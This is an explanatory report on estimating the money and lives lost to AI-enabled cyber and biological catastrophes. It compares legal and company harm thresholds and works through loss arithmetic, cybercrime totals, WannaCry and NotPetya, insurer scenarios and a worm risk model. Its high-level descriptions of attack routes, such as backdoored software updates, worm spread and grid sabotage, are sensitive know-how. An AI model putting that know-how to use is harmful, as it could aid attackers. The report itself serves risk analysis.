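# The cost in money and lives of AI-enabled cyber and biological catastrophes, and what it is worth paying to prevent them

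## What counts as a catastrophe, and the arithmetic behind a loss estimate

An AI-enabled catastrophe is a large-scale disaster that an artificial intelligence system helped cause. Most of the attention goes to cyberattacks, in which someone breaks into, disables or steals from computer systems, and biological attacks, in which someone deliberately releases a disease-causing agent. Economists, forecasters and safety researchers have tried to estimate what such disasters would cost in money and lives. Governments and companies need those estimates to decide how much prevention is worth paying for. The published figures differ enormously, partly because people disagree about the world, but also in good part because they count different things. An estimate may cover one disaster or a whole year of them, and it may include everything that criminals do or only what AI adds.

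### Where the official bars lie

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI organises its strictest precautions around "severe harm", which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company uses the framework to decide what safeguards a new model needs. It says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

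California's threshold is far lower. SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses that term for a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

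The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains California's definition almost word for word. The first version, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set the bar at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment that followed repealed the first text, including the 100-person bar. The current version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's figure also changed during drafting. An earlier committee analysis for the California Assembly describes a bar of more than 100 people, twice the final figure, so the final number looks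 negotiated rather than calculated.

OpenAI now works with two definitions of catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, uses the low statutory figures and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define the term differently.

| Document | People | Money | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not specified |
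| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | A single incident |
| New York RAISE Act, first version (repealed) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | Not specified |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | A single incident |
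| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion of property damage or loss | A single incident |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times California's statutory one in people and at least 200 times in money. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be five times California's monetary threshold but far short of OpenAI's "severe harm". The thresholds also imply very different dollar amounts per person. Equating 50 casualties with $1 billion gives $20 million per person, equating 2,000 with $200 billion gives $100 million, and an expert survey's threshold of 1 million deaths or $100 billion gives $100,000. Probably nobody meant these as prices (economists use a separate measure, the value of a statistical life), but the differences are a reason not to treat the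 two halves of any one threshold as equivalent.

The consequences of crossing each bar help explain why the laws set theirs lower than OpenAI does. The laws mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents, so a low bar adds little burden. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours in New York. At the upper, "Critical" tier of capability in its framework, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*. The company's definition of severe harm may change, because it is rewriting the framework, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported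 that August.

The two state laws cover a model that gives a person expert-level assistance with biological weapons, but they cover cyberattacks only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, the cyber clause excludes a $50 billion attack in which a criminal gang directs an AI system step by step. New York's law also doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as property loss, and both laws exclude information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than another such model. An estimate of "AI-enabled cyber losses" can therefore include large losses that neither legislature intended to cover.

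### One disaster, an average year, and the part due to AI

The statutory definitions, including the legal standard "foreseeable and material", attach no numerical probability to the events they describe. The casualty and dollar figures measure a *scenario loss*, meaning the casualties and financial damage one described disaster would cause if it happened. Most of the alarming numbers in public warnings about AI are also scenario losses, which is fine as long as nobody takes them for forecasts.

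Setting a budget requires the *expected annual loss*, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability in a given year. The *added risk* of an AI capability is the expected annual loss with that capability minus the expected annual loss without it.

These three figures can differ widely. Suppose that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The scenario loss is $1 trillion, and the expected annual loss is 1% of that, or $10 billion. If AI doubles the chance to 2%, the expected annual loss rises to $20 billion, of which $10 billion is added risk. The scenario loss is still $1 trillion.

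So one could accurately describe the same situation as a $1 trillion threat, an expected loss of $20 billion a year, or a $10 billion increase in expected annual loss due to AI. Many misreadings of headline figures come from confusing these. Calling the disaster "a $1 trillion cost of AI" overstates AI's yearly contribution a hundredfold and blames AI for a danger half of which existed anyway. The opposite error is just as easy. In the example, nearly every year costs nothing and a rare year costs $1 trillion, but $10 billion a year sounds like a loss that a large economy could absorb without noticing.

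An annual total of losses doesn't show whether any single incident came near the legal thresholds. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats that figure as a minimum, because many victims never report. The total is more than sixteen times the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, but it combines 859,532 complaints that average about $19,000 each.

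Some companies define their thresholds by added risk. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Added expected harm is the right measure of what a model changes, but the wording doesn't specify how many dollars or deaths a year would count as severe. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do and leave the expected harm to a separate judgement, so a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing the other's.

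### The general formula

Where does an expected annual loss come from when the disaster has never happened? The usual method is to break it into parts that one can estimate separately. Anterola and colleagues use this form for each route by which an attack might come:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

The expected annual loss is the sum of the results over all the routes, which for cybercrime might be theft, extortion and sabotage. The added risk is the expected annual loss with AI minus the loss without it.

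The trillion-dollar example fits the formula if, say, two groups a year attempt the attack and each has a 0.5% chance of success. That gives 0.01 expected successes a year, or about a 1% chance, and multiplying by $1 trillion gives the $10 billion. AI could double that by bringing in two more groups, raising each group's chance to 1%, or making a successful attack twice as destructive. The added risk is $10 billion in each case, but the remedies differ. Keeping dangerous capabilities from casual users reduces the number of attempts, for instance, while better backups reduce the harm. Because the terms multiply, modest changes compound. If AI doubled all three, the expected annual loss would rise eightfold to $80 billion, and the added risk would be $70 billion.

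*Uplift*, which belongs to the middle term, is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. The middle term often covers several steps that must all succeed. An intruder may have to get into a network, gain wider access, find the valuable machines and then do the damage. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the steps before it. With five steps at 50% each, the attack works about 3% of the time. If AI raises every step to 60%, the attack works nearly 8% of the time, two and a half times as often. If AI raises only one step to 60%, the chance of success rises by only a fifth, to just under 4%. A model's excellent performance at one stage is therefore weak evidence about the whole attack, and much depends on whether there is still a stage that AI does not help with.

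An attacker with a choice of ways in is more likely to succeed. Suppose that a deceptive email and a software flaw each work 30% of the time, independently of each other. An attacker who can try both gets in 51% of the time (one minus 0.7 × 0.7). Blocking just one of them lowers that chance to 30%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 30.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the AI-assisted harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's own servers, and below 1 when only vetted customers can. It may exceed 1 for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can no longer restrict users, who can remove the safeguards.

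The subtraction at the end depends on what "without AI" means. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The added risk of AI as a whole may be large by that measure, even if one more release adds close to zero risk compared with the models that rivals already offer. Both answers can be correct, and a company and its critics can each pick the one that suits them. An added-risk figure is hard to use without a stated baseline.

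The formula's inputs have to come from elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues say that the attack volumes, success rates and access factors in their cyber calculation are their own illustrative guesses. When they apply the same structure to biological attacks, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. Because the formula gives each assumption its own term, two people with different totals can find out which term they disagree about.

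### How often, how large, and how sure

Insurers and engineers often describe rare events by their *return period*, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 1-in-100-year loss has a 1% chance of happening each year. If that chance stays the same and one year has no influence on the next, the probability of at least one such loss is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred, and losses in two consecutive years are unlikely but possible. If AI doubles the yearly chance to 2%, the return period drops from 100 years to 50, and the ten-year probability rises to about 18%. Because AI changes so fast, the yearly chance is unlikely to stay the same for a century, so a return period is best read as a statement about the coming year.

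A return period covers only one size of loss, whereas an *exceedance curve* shows, for every size, the yearly probability of a loss at least that large. The curve can only fall as losses grow, since every $10 billion loss is also a loss of at least $1 billion. A hypothetical curve might show 20% for $1 billion, 5% for $20 billion and 1% for $200 billion. On that curve, a loss that meets California's financial threshold would happen about once in five years, and one that meets OpenAI's about once a century. Two people could agree on the whole curve and still appear to disagree about how likely a "catastrophe" is, because they use different thresholds.

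A scenario loss is a point on the curve's horizontal axis. If the curve describes total losses in a year, the area under it equals the expected annual loss. AI may raise the curve by making attacks of a given size more frequent, or extend it to the right by making larger attacks possible. The area between the old and new curves is the added risk.

Because these numbers are uncertain, estimators often give a *90% interval*, a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), whose work Anterola and colleagues take as their starting point, estimate that cybercrime costs the world roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They scaled up a survey of British businesses and a survey of American individuals to the whole world, and combined the results with global spending on security. The estimate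 includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, so a different but equally reasonable definition would shift the whole range.

That interval expresses uncertainty about what cybercrime costs in a year, and the uncertainty would remain even if every year were exactly alike. Its upper end is therefore not an estimate of the cost of a really bad year. The exceedance curve shows how much worse an exceptional year might be, and it can have wide uncertainty of its own at every point. The uncertainty about annual cost also carries over into any estimate of added risk calculated from it. If AI raised the worldwide cost by a tenth, the central estimate of added risk would be $50 billion a year, but the interval would run from $10 billion to $100 billion, even if the tenth were known exactly.

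## From recorded cyberattacks to losses of hundreds of billions of dollars

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a total that covers mostly small crimes. All three researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. The paper also reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Warnings about AI, however, usually concern a single enormous attack. The costliest attacks on record each came to a small fraction of $500 billion, so estimating the cost of a worse one requires building a scenario.

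### How GovAI reaches $500 billion

About $200 billion of the total falls on businesses and public bodies. That estimate starts with a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% of which had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Of those, 16% suffered tangible harm, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and reported an average cost of £8,260 for their worst incident. Averaged over all businesses, including those that lost nothing, that is about $726 each.

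Lukosiute and colleagues scale the figure for one British business up to the whole world. They multiply it by 3 to cover the year's other incidents, by the 1.4 million British businesses with employees, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 because the world economy is about 32 times the size of Britain's. The result is about $176 billion, which they round up to $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is a guess, as Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge. Businesses that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst one cost anything, the factor would be 1 and the worldwide figure about $60 billion. If all 20 were equally bad, it would be nearly $1.2 trillion. They lean towards the low end because a few serious incidents probably cause most of the damage. That seems right, but the choice of factor could still move the estimate by more than the width of their 90% interval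 ($100 billion to $1 trillion). The average cost is also uncertain. Fewer than 80 of the businesses that gave cost figures had 250 or more employees, so the average may depend heavily on whether the sample included one very large employer. The British government itself cautions against scaling up the cost data.

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that individuals lose another $200 billion a year. They start from a 2020 survey in which Breen and colleagues asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime. The answers imply an average loss of $49 per adult per year. Lukosiute and colleagues raise that by a quarter for inflation, scale it up to include kinds of crime the survey left out, and extend it to 267 million American adults and then to the world in proportion to GDP. Bank and card fraud makes up $38 of the $49. Only about 1.1% of respondents had lost money that way,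 so more than three-quarters of the worldwide figure is based on the answers of roughly 110 Americans.

The adjustment for missing crimes assumes that the six crimes make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but the table containing this calculation lists their 2024 share as 14%, because cryptocurrency and investment fraud have grown so much. Using 14% would raise estimated losses to individuals to about $440 billion a year and the overall total to about $740 billion. That total is still within the interval, but it suggests that $500 billion may be too low.

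The remaining $100 billion is spending on prevention. Market researchers' estimates of global cybersecurity spending in 2024 range from $155 billion to $244 billion, and outsiders can't check their methods. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint and count half of it as prevention. They assume the other half pays for recovery, which the business figure already includes.

Gangs in South-East Asia hold trafficked workers in compounds and force them to defraud people online. As a rough check, Lukosiute and colleagues also used reported quotas, ransoms and head counts to guess that scam workers worldwide bring in between $35 billion and $111 billion a year. That is compatible with $200 billion of losses to individuals, but hardly confirms it.

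### Why other totals are so different

The $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 is about a thirtieth of GovAI's figure, mostly because few victims report to the FBI. Its complaint centre hears mainly from Americans, and the centre's head once said that only 10% to 12% of American victims report. Multiplying by 10 to include those who don't report and by 3.8 to include the rest of the world turns $16.6 billion into about $630 billion. If 90% of victims reported, the same method would give $70 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in this range. People who lose large sums are probably more likely to report, so a factor of 10 may be too high. But the FBI counts little beyond victims' direct losses, and leaves out prevention and most of the cost of recovery.

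The widely repeated figure of $10.5 trillion a year is about twenty times GovAI's and would be roughly a tenth of world output. eSentire, a security company, published a similar figure of $9.5 trillion for 2024, which Lukosiute and colleagues list among the estimates with no published method. Security companies have a commercial reason to favour large numbers. That doesn't prove the figure wrong, but readers can't check it without a method.

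The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published its methods in 2018, along with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion from three models. The first two add up what companies could lose if attackers succeeded against everything exposed, without accounting for how likely an attack is. The $10.1 trillion model treats all assets as exposed, including cornfields. The $22.5 trillion model takes the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents, nearly all of them bad enough to attract notice, and applies it to whole industries. These totals are closer to the scenario losses described in the previous section than to annual losses. RAND was trying to measure exposure, so it is a mistake to quote its results as the cost of cybercrime.

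Even the more careful total is a poor way to detect AI's effect on cybercrime. If AI raised cybercrime by a fifth, the extra cost would be about $100 billion a year, but nobody could see the increase in the totals because they are uncertain by far more than a fifth.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

WannaCry and NotPetya were plausibly the most expensive single cyberattacks so far. Both were data-damaging worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers and encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. North Korea released WannaCry in 2017, and Russia released NotPetya weeks later. Both used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Among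 the other large attacks in a US government review, the most expensive was the hack of the government's Office of Personnel Management, which cost an estimated $760 million.

The NotPetya figure comes mostly from Crosignani and colleagues (2023), the only academic study with a stated method that Halstead and Righetti found. Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine. They then compared companies in those firms' supply chains with similar companies that had no link to the attack, and found that businesses further down the chain lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

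This estimate could be too high, because revenue that one firm loses often goes to a rival or arrives later. Beiersdorf, one of the affected companies, said €35 million of its sales had slipped into the next quarter. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti get about $17 billion when they add Ukraine and adjust for lower incomes there.

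A second method gives a much lower figure. Ukraine's finance minister claimed that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million. Halstead and Righetti divide that by some 500,000 Ukrainian infections, adjust the cost per infection to incomes in other countries, and arrive at $2.6 billion worldwide. Both inputs are uncertain. In the article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations". The infection count comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped.

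Halstead and Righetti found no systematic estimate of WannaCry's cost, so they made their own. At NotPetya's cost of about $17,000 per infection, WannaCry's 230,000 infections would come to $4 billion. They treat this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Their lower figure of $1 billion starts from an estimate that the worm cost English hospitals £6 million. Britain's health department estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if the world economy suffered in proportion to the health service, the two estimates would imply worldwide losses of $4.4 billion and $68 billion. They don't rely on that calculation, but it shows that the starting data leave the worldwide loss very uncertain. "About $1 billion" and "about $10 billion" are best read as orders of magnitude.

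### The worms that might have been

Both attacks did far less damage than they could have. Before encrypting a computer, WannaCry looked for a page at a nonsense web address and stopped if it found one. About seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address for a small fee, which activated this kill switch and halted most of the damage. NotPetya's creators were targeting Ukraine, and the worm spread within networks rather than directly from one to another. Microsoft had also issued a patch for the flaw that both attacks exploited in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya.

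Halstead and Righetti try three ways of pricing a version without those limits, had someone released it in 2017:

- WannaCry's infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. Eight more hours at that rate would have meant 24 million infected computers and $210 billion of damage. Thirteen more would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable machines, at a cost of $3.9 trillion.
- If NotPetya had cost the whole world 0.5% of GDP, as the minister claimed for Ukraine, the loss would have been $408 billion.
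- An official said that NotPetya had destroyed 5% of Ukraine's computers. The same share worldwide would be 100 million machines. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of replacing them at $25 billion, although at their assumed price of $500 each it comes to $50 billion.

They treat the larger results with caution. A worm slows down as it runs out of new targets, and defenders use the time to disconnect and patch their systems. Damage also eventually grows more slowly than infections, because a company that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its computers fail.

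They also rely on a worm scenario that the insurance marketplace Lloyd's of London published in 2019. An employee opens an infected email, and the worm spreads through the company's network and mails itself to everyone in the address books it finds. The scenario's three versions cost $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion. In the worst version, the worm infects 613,000 companies and deletes their backups. Of the $193 billion, $112 billion is lost output and consumption, $60 billion is knock-on losses at other businesses, $18 billion is cleanup, and only $2 billion is ransoms.

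The Lloyd's scenario implies a cost of about $2,600 per infected computer. If each of the roughly 73 million computers infected in its worst version cost as much as those hit by NotPetya, the total would exceed $1.2 trillion. Halstead and Righetti see the gap as a sign that their own estimate of the cost per infection is too high for a very large outbreak, although they also find parts of the Lloyd's calculation opaque. They conclude that a worst-case WannaCry or NotPetya would have cost on the order of $100 billion. This figure is a fairly cautious judgement based on models whose estimates differ by a factor of hundreds.

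Newer software makes such an attack harder. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security systems can recognise a worm by its behaviour. Halstead and Righetti therefore use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the cost of a major worm today, and $10 billion as a lower limit.

The expected annual loss based on recorded attacks is much smaller. Two worms each caused at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, which implies a roughly 13% annual chance of a worm that damaging. Their combined $11 billion averages somewhat under $1 billion a year. A $100 billion worm once a century would add another $1 billion a year, more than doubling the average, but the record contains no worm that large.

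### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university research group, modelled a much larger loss. They estimated that a hypothetical attack on the systems that carry payments between banks could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* describes the scenario. Attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that confirms transactions and verifies payments. The update goes out to tens of thousands of networks at once and opens a back door. Customers can't pay, banks can't clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The attackers scramble data and divert money to their own accounts, and investigators take months to find all the breaches. Businesses suffer further as confidence in financial institutions falls.

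The modellers estimate the attack's cost by comparing world GDP after it with a projection of GDP without it, and adding up the shortfall over five years. The United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. Europe loses $962 billion and Africa about $42 billion. The worldwide total of $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted average of three levels of severity. Lloyd's announced losses for the mildest and the most severe, and the average implies about $9 trillion for the middle one.

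| Severity | World GDP lost over five years | Stated probability | Stated return period | Return period if the probability covers five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 30 years | About 150 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied) | 0.50% | 200 years | About 1,000 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1,000 years | About 4,000 years |

Press coverage put the chance of the attack at about 1 in 30. That figure, more precisely 3.32%, is the probability of the mildest version, and the period it covers is unclear. The announcement gives it as the probability "in the next five years", but also calls the event "1 in 30-year". These descriptions conflict, because a 1-in-30-year event has a 3.3% chance of happening in any one year and about a 16% chance over five. If 3.32% is the chance over five years, the event would happen about once every 150 years on average.

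Lloyd's reports an "expected" loss of $140 billion, which is the $3.5 trillion multiplied by the combined probability of 3.94%. This is the expected annual loss if the probabilities are yearly, but if they cover five years, the annual figure is $28 billion. The Lloyd's guide to the method doesn't settle which is right, because its glossary defines probability as the likelihood in the next five years but also gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. The stated return periods fit the yearly reading, but the written definitions fit the five-year one, so anyone who uses the figure should give both.

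If Lloyd's figure is yearly, the average yearly cost of a kind of attack that has never happened is more than a quarter of the cost of all the cybercrime in GovAI's estimate. If the figure covers five years, the share is about 6%. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Lloyd's counts lost GDP and GovAI leaves out most lost business, but they show roughly how much the ambiguity matters.

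The Record also raises doubts about the scenario itself. The attack would have to break several independent systems, run by different organisations, at the same time. In its risk register, the British government considers an attack on just one such network and gives even that only a "remote chance". The scenario also seems somewhat inconsistent, because the thieves manage to move money while banks can't clear payments. Lloyd's acknowledges that attacks of this kind "have never been seen". Such scenarios also advertise cyber insurance, and more than a fifth of the world's premiums for it pass through the Lloyd's market. None of this shows that the attack is impossible, but the 3.32% isn't an observed frequency.

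### A blackout worth $100 billion

Power cuts are the other common basis for very large estimates. In a 2015 scenario by Lloyd's and Cambridge, hackers cut off electricity to 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal reported that the economic losses in the scenario were as much as $1 trillion, and Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's set a benchmark return period of 200 years. If that return period applied to the costliest version, the expected annual loss would be $5 billion.

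GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe published in July 2026, works backward from a loss of $100 billion to the kind of blackout that would cause it. About 100 million people would have to be without power for roughly a week. That implies a loss of around $140 per person per day, somewhat less than the average American produces.

At the same cost per person per day, the 2015 scenario would need 93 million people to go without power for about two and a half months to reach $1 trillion. So either that blackout lasts far longer for many people, or its modellers assumed a much higher daily cost. The number of people who lose power is a poor guide to the total cost unless we also know how long they go without it.

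A week-long blackout for 100 million people would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. If cost is proportional to disruption, GovAI's cost estimate for such a blackout implies that the worst recorded grid attack did about $10 million of damage. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but that a senior energy official says the threat is growing.

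Van der Merwe considers two routes to the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascade of failures and then keep the power from coming back. He finds that the main difficulty is organisational, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. No single technical obstacle separates today's attacks from either route. The most capable states may already be able to cause such a blackout, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside wartime.

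He concludes that the $100 billion blackout is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed only for that scenario, because an AI system that let less skilled groups cause one would probably pose more serious dangers in other areas first. Attacks costing $10 billion look qualitatively easier to carry out, and he thinks they may make a more useful threshold.

### Deaths, and why the estimates are in dollars

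Almost none of these estimates count deaths. Lukosiute and colleagues list death and loss of quality of life among the indirect costs of cybercrime, as the health sector's equivalent of lost revenue. They don't estimate any indirect costs because the available methods depend too heavily on judgement. They acknowledge that the harms they leave out, including the suffering of trafficked scam workers, may exceed those they count.

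Cyberattacks have also hit hospitals. NotPetya encrypted virtually every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected all of those in an American hospital network. But the two estimates of what WannaCry did to English health care are in pounds. Financial losses are easier to trace than deaths. A stolen payment leaves a record, but a patient who dies after a delayed test or operation was usually ill already, and an investigator has to work out whether prompt treatment would have saved them. Deaths in blackouts are hard to attribute for the same reason, since many of the people most at risk are old or sick. According to Fortune, the 2015 scenario does include a rise in mortality as health and safety systems fail, but its best-known figures are the $1 trillion and the insurance claims of about $70 billion.

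Cyberattacks have not killed people on the scale that early theorists of cyberwar predicted, and their effects have often been temporary and reversible. This is another reason some cyber estimates include no deaths, but the usual reason is that nobody tried to count them.

Dollar totals also give little weight to poor victims. In 2017, income per person in Ukraine was between a twentieth and a tenth of that in other countries NotPetya hit. Halstead and Righetti point out that losing a given sum hurts a poorer person more, so most of the dollar losses may have fallen elsewhere even if Ukrainians suffered most.

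### How far the record can test the scenarios

Tom Johansmeyer, who has collected published losses from large cyberattacks since 1998, argues that the danger is smaller than many people claim. Where sources disagree, he uses the higher figure, so that his argument holds even on the estimates least favourable to it. His list gives $65 billion for the SoBig worm and $67 billion for MyDoom, both from before 2005. Halstead and Righetti think most of these older figures are unreliable. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of SoBig's cost ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Even on the highest estimates, neither worm cost as much as $100 billion.

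The history of worms also gives sceptics some support. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even tens of millions of computers. One of them, ILOVEYOU, reached 50 million within ten days. WannaCry and NotPetya infected only hundreds of thousands each, although states were behind both. Security improved after the early outbreaks and would presumably improve again after a new one.

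The Lloyd's guide describes its scenarios as a way to test how well an organisation would cope, "rather than attempting to accurately predict individual outcomes". That is a fair answer to the criticism that the disasters never happen, since a bank can learn a lot from rehearsing an attack that never comes. It is a weaker defence of the $140 billion figure, because multiplying a scenario's losses by its probability produces a forecast, and people will use it as one.

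The absence of a rare event from the record is weak evidence about how likely it is. If the payments attack had a 3.94% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing none in twenty years. If 3.94% is instead the chance over five years, the chance of seeing none in twenty years rises to 85%. The damage in 2017 also stayed near $10 billion partly because of a kill switch and an attacker's choice of target, which nobody can count on next time.

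Two decades without a $100 billion cyberattack is strong evidence that such attacks don't come as often as once every five years on average, because at that rate the chance of going twenty years without one would be about 1%. It is little evidence against an average of one every fifty years, since the chance would then be about 67%.

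## How much AI adds to cyber losses

AI can add to cyber losses by increasing the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each one succeeds, or the damage from each success, for instance by enabling attackers to breach larger and better-defended victims.

How AI adds most to cyber losses depends on what holds attackers back today. Online fraud takes a lot of labour but little technical skill, so AI probably adds most by making the work cheaper. Very few people have the skills to build a destructive worm, and there AI would add most by supplying those skills.

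### The worm model

Halstead and Righetti, who built a risk model for worms, argue that most people can't release something like WannaCry or NotPetya because "elite exploits" are scarce. An elite exploit is a tool that can remotely take control of more than 10 million computers without the victims clicking on anything. They estimate that one costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, while brokers offer $1 million to $7 million for it. If ordinary hackers could make such tools, thousands of sellers would enter the market and the price would collapse. The known examples in use since 2020 came from governments, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one prize-winning security researcher.

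The model has five groups of attackers. For each group, Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance that at least one member would be willing, if able, to release a worm in a given year. They also estimate the chance that a member picked at random could make an elite exploit with a year's effort, and the chance that a member who already had such an exploit could do the rest of the work.

The researchers made their own estimates and also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In July and August 2025, 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) responded. In December 2025 and January 2026, 4 experts and 13 superforecasters responded. The experts were people the researchers could reach easily, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out the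 researchers' own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers with each other.

The table shows the median answers from the second wave, in the order researchers / experts / superforecasters.

| Attackers | Rough number | At least one willing | Able to make an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
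| Lone professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Teams of about 10, such as criminal gangs | 100–1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

AI assistance could matter so much because the people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. Halstead and Righetti therefore worry more about AI helping lone hackers than about it helping the most capable states, which can already build worms.

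Multiplying the three percentages in a row gives the yearly chance, *p*, that the group releases a worm. The chance that at least one group does so is one minus the chance that none of them does:

**chance of a worm = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

The expected annual loss from the first major worm is its annual probability multiplied by the damage it would cause, which Halstead and Righetti put at $1 billion to $150 billion. They leave out later worms because the first would change the odds of another, either by inspiring imitators or by prompting better defences.

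The calculation used the whole range of answers, but the medians alone show where the groups disagree. If AI makes no further progress, the medians imply a yearly chance of about 4% for the researchers, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Most of the experts' figure comes from their belief that one of the most capable states might well release a worm. The superforecasters worry more about gangs and states like North Korea.

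The lower figures fit the historical record better. If the chance of a major worm were 38% a year, the chance of seeing none from 2018 to 2025 would be only about 2%, although a smaller one could have escaped notice. The researchers had little evidence about the middle groups' abilities and moved those estimates towards the survey's, so their agreement with the respondents is weaker confirmation than it looks.

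### What happens if AI supplies the missing skill

Halstead and Righetti then asked respondents to imagine a study showing that AI lets a quarter of lone professionals make an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed by default that the AI was an open-weight model with no safeguards. They estimate that the expected annual loss from the first major worm would then rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. The upper ends of the 90% intervals around the underlying loss estimates are ten to a hundred times the lower ends.

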